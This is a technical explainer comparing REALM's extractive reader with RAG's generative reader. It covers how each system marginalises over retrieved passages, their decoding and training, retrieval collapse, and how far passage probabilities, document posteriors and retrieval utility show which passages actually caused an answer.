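Given the passage that calls Buckingham Palace the London residence of the British monarchy, the pretrained reader can predict "pounds" in the sentence about paying "twenty ___ at the Buckingham Palace gift shop". A fine-tuned reader with that passage could answer "London" or "the British monarchy", but not "pounds", because the passage doesn't contain that word.

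Balachandran and colleagues write that REALM ensures the answer is "always a span in the document", which reduces the risk of made-up answers. This is true of the fine-tuned question-answering system because its reader is extractive. A non-extractive reader using the same retriever would not provide this guarantee.

The guarantee also covers only the answer's wording. Lee and colleagues report that ORQA, asked when *Diary of a Wimpy Kid: Double Down* was published, answered "April 1, 2007". It had copied the date from a passage about the first book in the series, and the right answer was November 1, 2016. A person who checked the passage could notice this mistake. It is harder to check why the reader scored one span above another, since that depends on its weights. Only experiments with altered passages can show how closely the reader follows the text.

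### What an extractive reader cannot answer

The survey *Retrieving and Reading* (2021) says extractive readers assume that the text contains the correct answer. REALM's formula can't indicate when this assumption is false, because the probabilities of the spans in a passage always add up to 1. Some span therefore gets the highest probability even when none of them answers the question.

Sometimes the passage contains the necessary information in the wrong form. *Technical report on Conversational Question Answering* (2019) lists typical errors of an extractive model. Asked how many factors contribute to endemism (a species being confined to one place), the model returned "Physical, climatic, and biological factors". The expected answer was "Three", which required counting. When the question was "Who told her?" and someone in the passage said "Your mother told me", the model answered "mother".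 The reference answer was "Sandy's mother", which required working out who "your" referred to.

Such cases lower the best possible score only slightly. The same report estimated the highest score that any copied span could achieve on F1, a measure of word overlap that gives credit for partly correct answers. That score was 95.1 out of 100, so a model that wrote its own answers could gain at most 4.9 points. But these questions were about a passage that the system already had, and partial credit understates some of the loss.

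Yes-or-no questions need a separate mechanism, because a passage may answer the question without containing the word "yes" or "no". The system in *Answering while Summarizing* (2019) answers questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require evidence from more than one sentence. For each question, it first chooses among the labels "yes", "no" and "span", and copies words from the text only if it chooses "span". Because a "yes" doesn't correspond to any particular place in the text, the system also has to select the sentences that support it.

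REALM also has difficulty combining passages, because its reader processes them one at a time. Suppose someone asks which currency is used in the country where Buckingham Palace stands. One passage places the palace in the United Kingdom, and another gives the pound as the UK's currency. The reader has no access to the first passage while it processes the second. It might still select "pound" if its weights already hold the fact about the palace. The answer would then be copied word for word from the corpus, even though half of the reasoning behind it came from the weights.

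Finally, an extractive reader can't give a conclusion that no passage states. *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021), a survey of question-answering datasets, notes that multiple-choice tests avoid this limit and so allow a much wider range of questions, including ones about common sense and implicit information.

REALM's benchmarks barely test these limits. The version of Natural Questions it was tested on keeps only questions with short answers, about five word pieces at most. Most of these answers are names, dates and numbers, which are easy to copy.

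### Extraction today

Extractive systems are still in use where exact wording matters. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) applies one to more than 114,000 research papers on language processing. The system retrieves sections of papers and returns only text copied from them. Its best extractor is a model with 150 million parameters that labels each word piece as evidence or not, so it can pick out several spans at once. This extractor scored 53.6 on word-level F1, compared with 48.7 for the best large language model tested. The benchmark has only 20 queries and 100 sections, so the ranking is uncertain, but the low scores suggest that choosing the right words to copy remains difficult.

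Other systems mix copying with free writing. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that methods that only copy text lack the fluency and the ability to combine sources that complex questions require. But their main application, aircraft maintenance, requires exact quotations from approved manuals. Earlier hybrid systems let the model write the quotations itself, and in technical fields fewer than 40% of these could match the source exactly.

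In their solution, once the model writes an opening square bracket, the program allows only word pieces that continue a run of text found in a retrieved passage or close the bracket, and sets the probability of all others to zero. Quotations then matched the source almost perfectly, but the writing was somewhat less fluent. However, the rule sets no minimum length, so a single copied word counts as a quotation, and it does not restrict what the model writes outside the brackets.

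## How does RAG write an answer from retrieved passages?

RAG's reader is a generator, a model that writes its answer one word piece at a time and can choose any piece in its vocabulary. Given the passage about Buckingham Palace, it could answer "pounds", which REALM's fine-tuned reader could not. RAG therefore avoids most of the limits of extraction, but the wording of its answer is no longer guaranteed to appear in a passage.

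Lewis and colleagues built RAG from an existing retriever and an existing generator, and trained the two together only during fine-tuning. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* that "RAG" now more often means any system that retrieves text and then writes from it. The original RAG was a specific model with its own equations for combining passages.

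### The retriever and the generator

The retriever is DPR, and the corpus is the December 2018 English Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. Unlike REALM's retriever, DPR was trained on questions paired with relevant passages. For Natural Questions, Karpukhin and colleagues used the passages that human annotators had marked as containing the answer. TriviaQA has no such marks, so they used the highest-ranked keyword search result that contained the answer. They ended up with about 59,000 training questions from Natural Questions and 60,000 from TriviaQA.

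The training objective has the same form as the inverse cloze task, with a real question in place of the removed sentence. In a batch of 128 questions, the retriever has to score each question's own passage above the other questions' 127 passages. Most of those are about unrelated subjects and easy to rule out, so Karpukhin and colleagues added, for each question, a passage that shares many of its words but doesn't contain the answer. With these harder examples, the answer appeared in the top five passages for 65.8% of development questions, up from 55.8%.

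The generator is BART-large, a Facebook model with 406 million parameters. Its encoder turns the input text into vectors. Its decoder then writes the output one token (word piece) at a time, using those vectors and the tokens it has already written. During pretraining, BART learned to restore text that had been corrupted in various ways. RAG joins the question and one passage end to end to form BART's input. REALM used retrieval during pretraining, but RAG's retriever and generator did not.

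The two components have 626 million parameters in total, but the index of passage vectors takes up far more space. It needed about 100 gigabytes of memory, and Lewis and colleagues later compressed it to 36.

### One passage for the whole answer, or one for each token

The generator processes the question with each passage separately, so the same answer gets a different probability under each one. RAG has two versions, which marginalise over the passages differently.

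RAG-Sequence treats a single passage as the source of the whole answer. It uses the same sum as REALM, except that the reader's probability is now a product over tokens:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ_z *p*(*z* | *x*) Π_i *p*(*y*_i | *x*, *z*, *y*_1:i−1)

Here *x* is the question, *z* is one of the retrieved passages, *y*_i is the answer's *i*-th token, and *y*_1:i−1 is the tokens before it. The product gives the probability of the whole answer under one passage. The formula weights each product by that passage's retrieval probability and adds up the results. The result is an approximation because the sum leaves out passages the retriever did not return.

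RAG-Token allows a different passage to be the source of each token. Its formula has the sum and the product the other way round:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Π_i Σ_z *p*(*z* | *x*) *p*(*y*_i | *x*, *z*, *y*_1:i−1)

For each token, RAG-Token averages the generator's predictions over all the retrieved passages, then multiplies these averages together. This gives the same result as RAG-Sequence when the answer is one token long, but the results can differ a great deal for longer answers.

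Suppose two people share a name and a user asks when that person was born. The first passage, with a weight of 0.6, is about someone born in June 1946. The second, with a weight of 0.4, is about someone born in May 1977. For simplicity, let the month and the year be one token each. With the first passage, the generator gives "June" a probability of 0.9 and "1977" a probability of 0.1. With the second, it gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The two versions then score the answer "June 1977" as follows:

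RAG-Sequence: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

RAG-Token: (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.58 × 0.42 ≈ 0.24

If the remaining probability goes to the other month and the other year, the four possible answers score:

| Answer | First passage alone | Second passage alone | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1946 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| May 1977 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
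| June 1977 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| May 1946 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

"June 1977" is wrong for both people, and the generator gives it a low probability with either passage. RAG-Token still ranks it above "May 1977", which is correct for one of them, because RAG-Token uses the original passage weights for every token. The probability of "June" comes almost entirely from the first passage, but the second passage still has a weight of 0.4 when RAG-Token generates the year. In RAG-Sequence, the word "June" in effect raises the first passage's weight from 0.6 to 0.93, so the year that follows is probably 1946.

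With a third passage, RAG-Token can rank the mixed-up answer first. Suppose the passages have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and point almost with certainty to June 1946, May 1977 and March 1977, respectively. "June" is then the most likely month, at 0.4, and "1977" the most likely year, at 0.6. RAG-Token multiplies these and gives "June 1977" a probability of 0.24, more than any other date, although no passage supports it. RAG-Sequence gives that date a probability close to zero.

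Something similar seems to happen in practice. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) compares chat models that use BART as the generator. Researchers rated 100 replies from each model and counted a reply as a hallucination if some of it was false or mixed up different ideas. With five retrieved passages, the rate was 9.6% for RAG-Sequence and 17.0% for RAG-Token, compared with 68.2% for BART without retrieval. With only 100 replies per model, the gap between the two RAG models could be chance. However, RAG-Sequence's replies also shared more words than RAG-Token's with the text the human speaker had relied on in the original conversation.

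RAG-Token's rate rose to 21.5% when it received 25 passages instead of five. The rate also rose, from 7.9% to 19.8%, for a model that combines passages in another way, so averaging token by token cannot be the only cause.

### Finding the answer with the highest score

The formulas give the probability of any particular answer, but the system can't try every possible string of words, so it needs a search procedure. The two versions need different procedures.

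At each step, RAG-Token averages the token probabilities over the passages, so it can use an ordinary search as if the probabilities came from a single model. A greedy search takes the most probable token every time. A beam search keeps several of the best partial answers, because one that starts with a less probable token may end up more probable overall.

The score in RAG-Sequence doesn't split into separate steps in this way, so the system runs one search for each passage and pools the answers. In the two-passage example, the searches find "June 1946" and "May 1977". The generator then scores each candidate under every passage, including those whose own search did not produce it, and RAG-Sequence adds up the weighted results. Lewis and colleagues call this Thorough Decoding. "June 1946" scores 0.49 and "May 1977" scores 0.33, while "June 1977" is never a candidate.

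Fifty passages can produce up to 50 different candidates, each of which may need scoring under the 49 other passages. This is practical when the answers are short, and Lewis and colleagues did it for question answering. For longer outputs they used Fast Decoding, which sets a candidate's probability to zero under any passage for which the search did not find it. In the example, this barely changes the scores, which become 0.486 and 0.324.

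RAG-Sequence can only output an answer that the generator wrote with a single retrieved passage as its input, whereas RAG-Token may output one that the generator would not have written from any single passage.

### Fine-tuning the two parts together

Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned RAG on pairs of inputs and outputs, such as questions and their answers, without indicating the right passage. Training raised the logarithm of the total probability, as in REALM. It updated the generator and the network that encodes the question, while the passage vectors and the index stayed frozen. The system retrieved either five or ten passages for each question, and the number made no significant difference.

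In RAG-Sequence, the retriever's learning signal is the same as REALM's: a passage's score rises if the generator does better than average with it. Repeating the calculation for RAG-Token gives a separate signal for each token, and these add up:

*r*(*z*) = Σ_i [*p*(*y*_i | *x*, *z*, *y*_1:i−1) / *p*(*y*_i | *x*, *y*_1:i−1) − 1] *p*(*z* | *x*)

Suppose "June 1977" were the right answer in the two-passage example. Training would not change RAG-Sequence's retriever, because the answer has the same probability, 0.09, under both passages. In RAG-Token, the first passage would gain 0.33 for "June" and lose 0.46 for "1977", a net loss of 0.13, and the second passage would gain 0.13. Training would therefore move the two passages' weights closer together, making "June 1977" more probable.

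To measure how much the retriever contributes, Lewis and colleagues also trained versions with a frozen retriever and with keyword search. These are the exact-match scores on the development questions of Natural Questions:

| Retriever | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token |
|---|---|---|
| DPR, question encoder fine-tuned | 44.0 | 43.5 |
| DPR, frozen | 41.2 | 37.8 |
| Keyword search | 31.8 | 29.7 |

Most of the gain over keyword search came before the joint training, because DPR had already been trained on questions from this dataset. Keyword search did slightly better than the fine-tuned retriever on FEVER, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia. Lewis and colleagues suggest this is because the claims are mostly about named people and things, which suits word matching.

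Lewis and colleagues found that RAG performed well without updates to the passage vectors. This may hold only where the retriever already suits the task. Cao and colleagues trained a RAG model on OR-QuAC, a set of conversations with a corpus of 68,000 passages, and rebuilt the index of passage vectors every 100 steps. The right passage then came first 47.8% of the time, compared with 39.0% when the vectors stayed frozen. With all of Wikipedia, one rebuild took six hours, so rebuilding every 100 steps would have added 1,200 hours to a single experiment. Rebuilding every 2,000 to 5,000 steps improved results only slightly.

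### The results in 2020 and after

RAG had the best published scores on three of the four question-answering sets it was tested on. The exception was TriviaQA, where DPR with its extractive reader did better:

| System | How it answers | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | CuratedTREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | copies | 40.4 | not tested | 40.7 | 46.8 |
| DPR | copies | 41.5 | 57.9 | 41.1 | 50.6 |
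| RAG-Token | writes | 44.1 | 55.2 | 45.5 | 50.0 |
| RAG-Sequence | writes | 44.5 | 56.8 | 45.2 | 52.2 |

(Outside Natural Questions, DPR's figures are for a version that combines it with keyword search. REALM's figures are the better of its two versions on each set.)

RAG can also do tasks where there is no answer to copy from a passage, such as writing questions for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Each question is a fact, and contestants name the person or thing it describes. Given the answer "Washington", RAG-Token wrote "It's the only U.S. state named for a U.S. president". BART on its own wrote that the state has the most counties in the US, which is false.

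Lewis and colleagues showed people 452 pairs of such questions, one from BART and one from RAG-Token, and asked which was more factual. The raters could look things up on the internet. They preferred RAG's question in 42.7% of cases and BART's in 7.1%. They judged both good in 11.7% and both poor in 17.7%, and had no majority view in the remaining 20.8%. (The paper's text gives 17% for "both good", but only the table's 11.7% makes the figures add up to 100%.) They also judged RAG's question more specific in 37.4% of cases and BART's in 16.8%.

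These ratings show that retrieval made the writing more accurate. But the raters checked the statements against outside sources rather than the passages RAG had retrieved, so the ratings don't show that any statement came from a passage.

Another test used MS MARCO, a set of questions put to a search engine, with answers in full sentences. When asked "what currency needed in scotland", both versions of RAG answered the pound or pound sterling, and so did BART, which had no passages. RAG also sometimes gave a correct answer that appeared in none of the passages it had retrieved.

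### Was writing better than copying?

Lewis and colleagues concluded that unconstrained generation outperforms earlier extractive approaches, even on tasks designed for extraction. They pointed out that a passage with clues to the answer can help a generator even if it doesn't contain the answer word for word. But RAG's lead over REALM cannot be attributed to this alone, because the two systems differ in several other ways.

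First, RAG's retriever had learned from questions paired with good passages. DPR's results show how useful this is, because DPR copies its answers as REALM does and scored 1.1 points higher than REALM without any retrieval in pretraining. RAG also has a larger reader, with 406 million parameters to REALM's 110 million. And RAG-Sequence used 50 passages for each test question, while REALM used five. REALM's passages are longer, but RAG still had about five times as much text. This figure relies on Karpukhin and colleagues' estimate that ten of DPR's passages are roughly comparable to five of ORQA's, which are the same length as REALM's.

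The extra passages probably helped. RAG-Sequence's accuracy kept rising as it received more passages at test time, while RAG-Token's peaked at ten. The benefit may be smaller for a system that copies its answers from the passages, since DPR's extractive reader scored 41.5 with 50 passages and 40.8 with ten.

*RECONSIDER* (Iyer, Min and colleagues, 2020) provided a fairer comparison a few months later. It kept DPR's retriever and extractive approach but used a larger reader, with about 335 million parameters. It scored 44.6 on Natural Questions, level with RAG, and 60.9 on TriviaQA, about four points higher than RAG-Sequence. On the two smaller sets, the systems were within 1.3 points of each other. The comparison is still imperfect because this reader received 100 passages and was pretrained differently from BART. Even so, a larger reader was enough to close the three-point gap between DPR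 and RAG on Natural Questions without any generation. Balachandran and colleagues closed REALM's gap with RAG by combining better training with 100 passages at test time.

Using several passages at once did help generation. RAG's generator takes only one passage as input at a time, so neither version of RAG can use a fact from one passage to interpret another. *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduced a design called Fusion-in-Decoder. Its encoder processes each passage separately, together with the question, but its decoder can use the vectors of all the passages while it writes each token. With 100 passages from DPR and a 770-million-parameter T5 model, it scored 51.4 on Natural Questions, about seven points higher than RAG. A version with 220 million parameters, a little over half the size of BART-large,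 scored 48.2.

Fusion-in-Decoder's design makes answers harder to trace. It doesn't use the retrieval probabilities when it generates an answer, so there is no sum over passages from which to calculate how much each one contributed.

Izacard and Grave took their result as evidence that generators combine passages better than extractive models do. They noted that most extractive models seemed to stop improving at around 10 to 20 passages, although Balachandran and colleagues' version of REALM later kept improving up to about 120. Letting information pass between passages also helped extractive models. In *FiE*, Kedia, Zaidi and Lee (2022) gave an extractive model this ability and beat the previous best result on Natural Questions by 2.5 points, with a quarter of the parameters.

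RAG's original method also scores higher with better components. Cao and colleagues used it in 2025 to train a newer retriever and Mistral-7B, a generator about 17 times as large as BART. They scored 50.5 on Natural Questions, six points higher than RAG in 2020 but still below Fusion-in-Decoder. Giving the generator all ten retrieved passages as one input raised the score to 51.1.

### Doing without the null document

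Lewis and colleagues also tried giving RAG a null document, an empty passage like the one among REALM's candidates. They tested three ways of scoring it against the other passages: learning a vector for it, learning a single fixed score, and training a small neural network to predict the score. None of these improved performance, so they left the null document out.

Wikipedia doesn't contain the answers to some questions in MS MARCO, such as one about the weather in Volcano, California. On this dataset, RAG learned to return the same set of passages every time for questions that were less likely to benefit from retrieval. These passages were something of a substitute for a null document, and Lewis and colleagues took this as a sign that RAG may not need one.

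A null document may not be needed for accuracy, but without one RAG has no baseline for measuring how much a passage helped (its retrieval utility). RAG's retrieval probabilities always add up to 1 over real passages, so a user sees a list of weighted Wikipedia extracts even when none of them was useful. The user can't tell from the list which passages informed the answer and which were only placeholders.

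### When retrieval collapses

In preliminary experiments on some tasks, such as writing stories, RAG's retriever began to return the same passages whatever the input was. The generator then learned to ignore them, and RAG performed no better than BART alone. Lewis and colleagues call this retrieval collapse.

The model couldn't recover because once the generator ignores the passages, the retriever gets no training signal and keeps returning passages that the generator ignores. REALM's warm start was meant to prevent this cycle, but RAG's retriever was already good when fine-tuning began, so a warm start does not rule out a later collapse. The passage vectors were frozen, so the fault must have been in the question encoder, which had come to produce vectors that all matched the same few passages.

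Lewis and colleagues offer two possible causes of retrieval collapse, neither of which they tested. Stories may depend less on facts than answers do, or their length may make the signal to the retriever less informative. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing*, a 2024 survey, still lists retrieval collapse among the difficulties of training a retriever and a generator together.

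Paranjape, Khattab and colleagues (2021), in *Hindsight*, studied a milder form of the problem and proposed a third cause. In an open-ended conversation, many passages could lead to a good reply, but the training data contains only one reply, which draws on one passage. RAG's objective trains the generator to base its reply on whatever relevant passage it receives. It also trains the generator to make the recorded reply much less probable with any passage except the one it came from, so that the retriever can learn which passage that was. These goals conflict, so the generator gets worse at one as it gets better at the other.

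Their solution is a second retriever, used only in training, that searches with both the input and the recorded reply. Its probabilities *Q*(*z* | *x*, *y*) estimate the document posterior, the probability that each passage was behind the reply. Training then maximises a quantity that can never exceed the logarithm of RAG's total:

log *p*(*y* | *x*) ≥ E_Q[log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)] − KL(*Q* ‖ *p*(*z* | *x*))

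The first term is the average log-probability that the generator gives the reply. The average is taken mostly over passages that fit the reply, so the generator learns to use them. The second term measures how far the ordinary retriever's probabilities are from those of the second retriever, and training reduces this difference.

Paranjape and colleagues tested this on Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one speaker draws on Wikipedia. The passage the speaker used was in the ordinary retriever's top ten 63.9% of the time, compared with 52.8% under RAG's objective. The replies also had 19% more overlap with the top passage, counting only rarer words that were not already in the conversation. On MS MARCO, where a question usually has one right answer, the retriever improved only from 53.2% to 54.4%.

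## What can an inspector read in each system?

The argument that REALM and RAG make answers traceable is that both keep their memory as text and can report which passages they retrieved for a question, so a person can read those passages and check the answer against them.

Guu and colleagues saw REALM's ability to trace answers to documents as an advance on earlier neural networks, whose searchable memories held "unnamed value vectors" instead. RAG's memory is both "human-readable" and "human-writable", as Lewis and colleagues put it, so testers can edit a passage and see whether the answer changes.

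All three steps are true of both systems. They still don't establish that a given answer came from the passages on the list.

### Three questions about an answer

An inspector might ask which passages the system retrieved, which of them support its answer, or which of them caused it to give that answer. These can be different sets of passages.

The system's records show which passages it retrieved. To find out which passages support the answer, a person or a program has to compare them with it. This comparison doesn't involve the model, so a passage found afterwards could support the answer just as well as one the system retrieved. To find out whether a passage caused the answer, someone has to establish what the model would have said without it or with a different one.

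A passage can cause an answer without supporting it, as the passage on Nixon's "southern strategy" could do for the question about the Environmental Protection Agency. A passage can also support an answer that the model would have given anyway. BART named Scotland's currency without any passages, so a retrieved passage about Scottish money would confirm RAG's answer but might not be the reason RAG gave it.

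Good retrieval scores also don't show that RAG based its verdict on the retrieved passages. For the claims in FEVER, Lewis and colleagues compared the articles that RAG retrieved with those that annotators had marked as evidence. The top passage came from a marked article 71% of the time, and at least one of the top ten did so 90% of the time. This is a good result, since RAG was trained without FEVER's evidence labels. But a long article contains many passages, so a matching title doesn't even show that the retrieved passage contained the evidence.

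Someone checking whether one answer is right only needs to find support for it. What caused the answer matters more to people who rely on the system over time, because correcting a passage only helps if the system's answers depend on it.

### Retrieval probabilities

Both systems can report each passage's retrieval probability, *p*(*z* | *x*), which shows how highly the retriever scored the passage relative to the other candidates. The retriever computes this probability before the reader produces any output, so it does not depend on the answer.

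The probability is also purely relative, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Two passages with scores of 7 and 3 get probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and so do two passages with scores of −93 and −97. A passage with a probability near 1 may therefore be an excellent match or only the best of a bad set. The raw scores are of limited help in telling these cases apart, because the training objective uses only the probabilities and doesn't set the score a good match should have.

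### The place of a copied answer

An inspector can also see the exact words that a fine-tuned REALM copied and the passage they came from. This is the most precise readout either system offers. It shows that those words, at that position in the passage, received the highest combined score from the retriever and the reader.

The location of the copied answer doesn't prove that REALM needed this passage. If three of the five passages name the pound, REALM points to only one of them, and without that one it would probably have copied the same word from another. The location also doesn't prove that the passage supports the answer, as the wrong publication date for the *Diary of a Wimpy Kid* book showed.

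RAG generates its answer rather than extracting it from a passage, so it has no location to report. A program can search the retrieved passages for the answer's words afterwards, but a match only shows that the same words appear in both, because the generator may have produced them from its parameters.

### The document posterior

Both systems calculate an answer's probability as a sum over passages (RAG-Token does so for each token), and an inspector can split this sum up again. By Bayes' rule, passage *z* contributes the share

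*p*(*z* | *y*, *x*) = *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*) *p*(*z* | *x*) / *p*(*y* | *x*)

This is the document posterior. It depends on how highly the retriever rated the passage and on how probable the answer was once the reader had processed it. The example with three candidates that illustrated REALM's training can also illustrate this measure. Dividing each candidate's product by the total of 0.30 gives its posterior:

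| Candidate | Retrieval probability | Probability of the right words | Document posterior | Retrieval utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Passage B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 2.77 |
| Null document | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 |

The retriever ranked passage A above passage B, but passage B accounts for 80% of the answer's probability. An inspector who had only the retrieval probabilities would have started with the wrong passage.

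An inspector can apply the calculation to any answer, right or wrong, without knowing the correct one. The calculation's weakness is that the model's equations assume exactly one candidate is the source of the answer. The candidates' posteriors therefore add up to 1, which leaves no credit for the model's weights.

If the reader has memorised the answer and gives it a probability of 0.9 with every candidate, including the null document, the posteriors equal the retrieval probabilities: 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Passage A would then get half the credit for an answer that no passage affected. The null document, which comes closest to representing the weights, would get only a fifth.

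Guu and colleagues describe the links that REALM learns between sentences and passages as "model-centric". The term also fits the posterior, because a high value marks a passage that helped the model, which may not be one a person would choose as evidence.

### Retrieval utility

As a formula, with ∅ standing for the null document, retrieval utility is

RU(*z* | *x*) = log *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*) − log *p*(*y* | ∅, *x*)

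In the example, passage A doubles the probability of the right words, from 0.05 to 0.1, so its utility is ln 2 = 0.69. Passage B raises the probability sixteenfold, to 0.8, so its utility is ln 16 = 2.77. If the reader had memorised the answer and predicted it equally well with every candidate, all the utilities would be zero, so an inspector could detect this case from the utilities but not from the posterior.

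Passage A has positive utility even though training lowers its score, because utility measures a passage against using no evidence, while training measures it against the average over all candidates.

A negative utility means that the reader did better without the passage. Guu and colleagues say this can happen because the passage is irrelevant, the blank doesn't require knowledge of the world, or the fact is so common that the weights already hold it. An inspector cannot tell from the number alone whether the passage was bad or unnecessary.

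Guu and colleagues used the measure to track training, not to explain individual answers. Utility rose steadily during pretraining and predicted later performance on questions better than the model's overall success at filling in blanks did.

The measure needs a known answer, so it is harder to use once the system is answering real questions. In pretraining, the answer is the words the program hid, but a user who asks a question doesn't know the answer. An inspector could put the system's own answer into the formula, but the result would then show how far a passage pushed the model towards that answer, whether or not it was correct.

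The utility measure fails for the fine-tuned REALM because its extractive reader can only copy answers from a passage. With an empty passage, the answer's probability is zero, so every passage that contains the answer has infinite utility. RAG has no null document. A tester could still run its generator with an empty passage, but RAG's fine-tuning never included one, so the unfamiliar input could itself change the result.

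The posterior and the utility both describe how the reader's output varies from one candidate to another, but not how the reader used the text. In the "Fermat" example, neither can show whether the reader reasoned by analogy with 257 or whether the text only helped it retrieve something stored in its weights.

### The Hemingway example

Lewis and colleagues examined the posterior at each token of a *Jeopardy!* question that RAG-Token wrote from the input "Hemingway" and five retrieved passages. The question described *The Sun Also Rises* as a novel "by this author of" *A Farewell to Arms*. One passage mentioned *A Farewell to Arms* and its basis in Hemingway's wartime experiences, and another named *The Sun Also Rises* as his debut novel.

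In RAG-Token, each token has its own posterior:

*p*(*z* | *x*, *y*_1:i) = *p*(*z* | *x*) *p*(*y*_i | *x*, *z*, *y*_1:i−1) / Σ_z′ *p*(*z′* | *x*) *p*(*y*_i | *x*, *z′*, *y*_1:i−1)

The posterior was high for the passage about the debut novel when the generator wrote "Sun", and for the passage about *A Farewell to Arms* when it started the second title. After the first token of each title, the posterior flattened for the rest of the title.

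An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two passages each have a retrieval probability of 0.5. The generator gives "Sun" a probability of 0.6 with the passage that names the book and 0.02 with the other, so the first passage's posterior is 0.6 / 0.62, or about 0.97. After "The Sun", the generator may give "Also" a probability of 0.99 with either passage, and both posteriors return to 0.5.

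Lewis and colleagues inferred that the generator could complete the titles from its weights. To check this, they gave partial sentences to BART without any passages. Given "The Sun", BART completed the title correctly, but then repeated *The Sun Also Rises* where RAG had named *A Farewell to Arms*. Given the sentence up to the "A" of the second title, BART completed *A Farewell to Arms* as well.

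So the passages seem to have determined which books RAG mentioned, while the weights were enough to complete each title. BART repeated the first title, which fits this account because it had no passage to suggest a second book. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the passages guide the generator and draw out specific knowledge already in its weights.

The check shows that the weights were sufficient, but not that RAG relied on them. With the passage about the debut novel as input, the generator could have copied "Also Rises" from it or produced it from its weights, and the posterior would look the same either way. The check also covers only a single example about two very famous books. For an obscure title that BART could not complete from its weights, the posterior might stay high to the last word.

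When the posterior is flat, with similar values for all five passages, the words may not have depended on any of them. An inspector could easily misread the similar values as evidence that all five contributed.

### What each system offers

An inspector can read different things in REALM's pretraining task than in its later question answering, so the table treats the two separately. The last column is for a closed-book model such as T5.

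| Readout | REALM, filling a blank | REALM, answering a question | RAG | Closed-book model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of retrieved passages | Seven, plus the null document | Five | Up to 50 in the 2020 tests | None |
| Retrieval probabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact place of the answer | No | Yes | No | No |
| Document posterior | Yes | Yes | For the whole answer (RAG-Sequence) or each token (RAG-Token) | No |
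| Retrieval utility | Yes, since the hidden words are known | No, since nothing can be copied from an empty passage | Not without adding an empty passage | No |
| Readable reason for a passage's score | No | No | No | Not applicable |
| Training text behind the weights | No | No | No | No |

The last two rows show what an inspector cannot read even when the corpus is readable. Both concern facts or preferences that training has stored in weights, and researchers have tried to recover each.

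### Why did this passage score high?

*IMRNNs* (2026), a paper on making retrieval more interpretable, notes that dense retrievers like DPR dominate current RAG systems "yet operate as black boxes". A high score is supposed to mean that a passage is relevant, but controlled tests have shown that it can also reflect features that have little to do with relevance.

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared retrievers' scores for pairs of texts that differed in one respect, using 250 questions. The retrievers gave higher scores to short texts than to longer ones with the same evidence, and to texts with the evidence at the beginning than to those with it further on. They also gave higher scores to texts that repeated the name in the question and to exact matches, so for a question about the "US", a text with "US" scored higher than one with "United States".

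The hardest test paired a text containing the answer with a foil that combined several of these features. One question asked who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The foil gave the game's name twice, followed by a sentence about its mixed reviews. The other text named the publisher, Ubisoft, but surrounded that sentence with eight unrelated ones. The best of the eight retrievers tested ranked the text with the answer above the foil in only 8% of pairs. When Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the foil, the retrievers ranked the foil higher every time, and GPT-4o models did worse with that foil than with no text.

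These pairs are much harder than ordinary searches. A passage from a Wikipedia article usually stays on one subject, so its evidence is not buried like this. Dragon+, one of the retrievers tested, scored only 1.2% on the foil test, but its top-ten recall on Natural Questions was 74%. The foil test shows what can raise a score but doesn't measure how often this misleads a search.

Position within a passage probably matters little for REALM and RAG, because their passages are short. *PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent retrievers on texts of different lengths. Scores in the worst position were on average 18% lower than in the best for texts of up to 512 tokens, and 41% lower for texts of around 1,500 to 2,000 tokens. REALM's and RAG's passages fall well within the shorter group, but many newer systems search longer texts. Most retrievers favoured the beginning, though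 one, NV-Embed-v2, favoured the end.

Such a preference can come from the training data. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight language models as retrievers, using about 41,000 questions per run. In separate runs, the evidence was always at the beginning of the text, always in the middle, always at the end, or spread evenly over the three. All eight models came to favour the position they had seen in training. For BERT-base, the kind of network behind the retrievers in REALM and RAG, the gap between the best and worst positions was 28% after training on early evidence and 53% after training on late evidence. Balanced training reduced it to 14%. An inspector could not discover this cause by reading the retrieved passages, because it lies in the retriever's training texts.

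### Making the vectors readable

An inspector can divide a score among words to see which ones contributed to it. Fayyaz and colleagues used a method called DecompX, which splits the vectors of the question and the text into a part for each token. The inner products of these parts form a map of which pairs of words raised the score. In one case, the map showed that "gomez" in a question had failed to match "gomes" in a text. It also showed that names appearing in both the question and the text received more weight than the words that answered the question.

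Another approach is to look for concepts in a vector with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the vector as a combination of a few items from a long list and then rebuilds the vector from them. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained several on the vectors of a retriever called SimLM. Their list was 32 times as long as the vector, and the version they tested on people used about 32 items for each text. A language model read the passages in which each item was strongest and then named the item. For a passage about prices in the 1960s, the strongest item was "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960".

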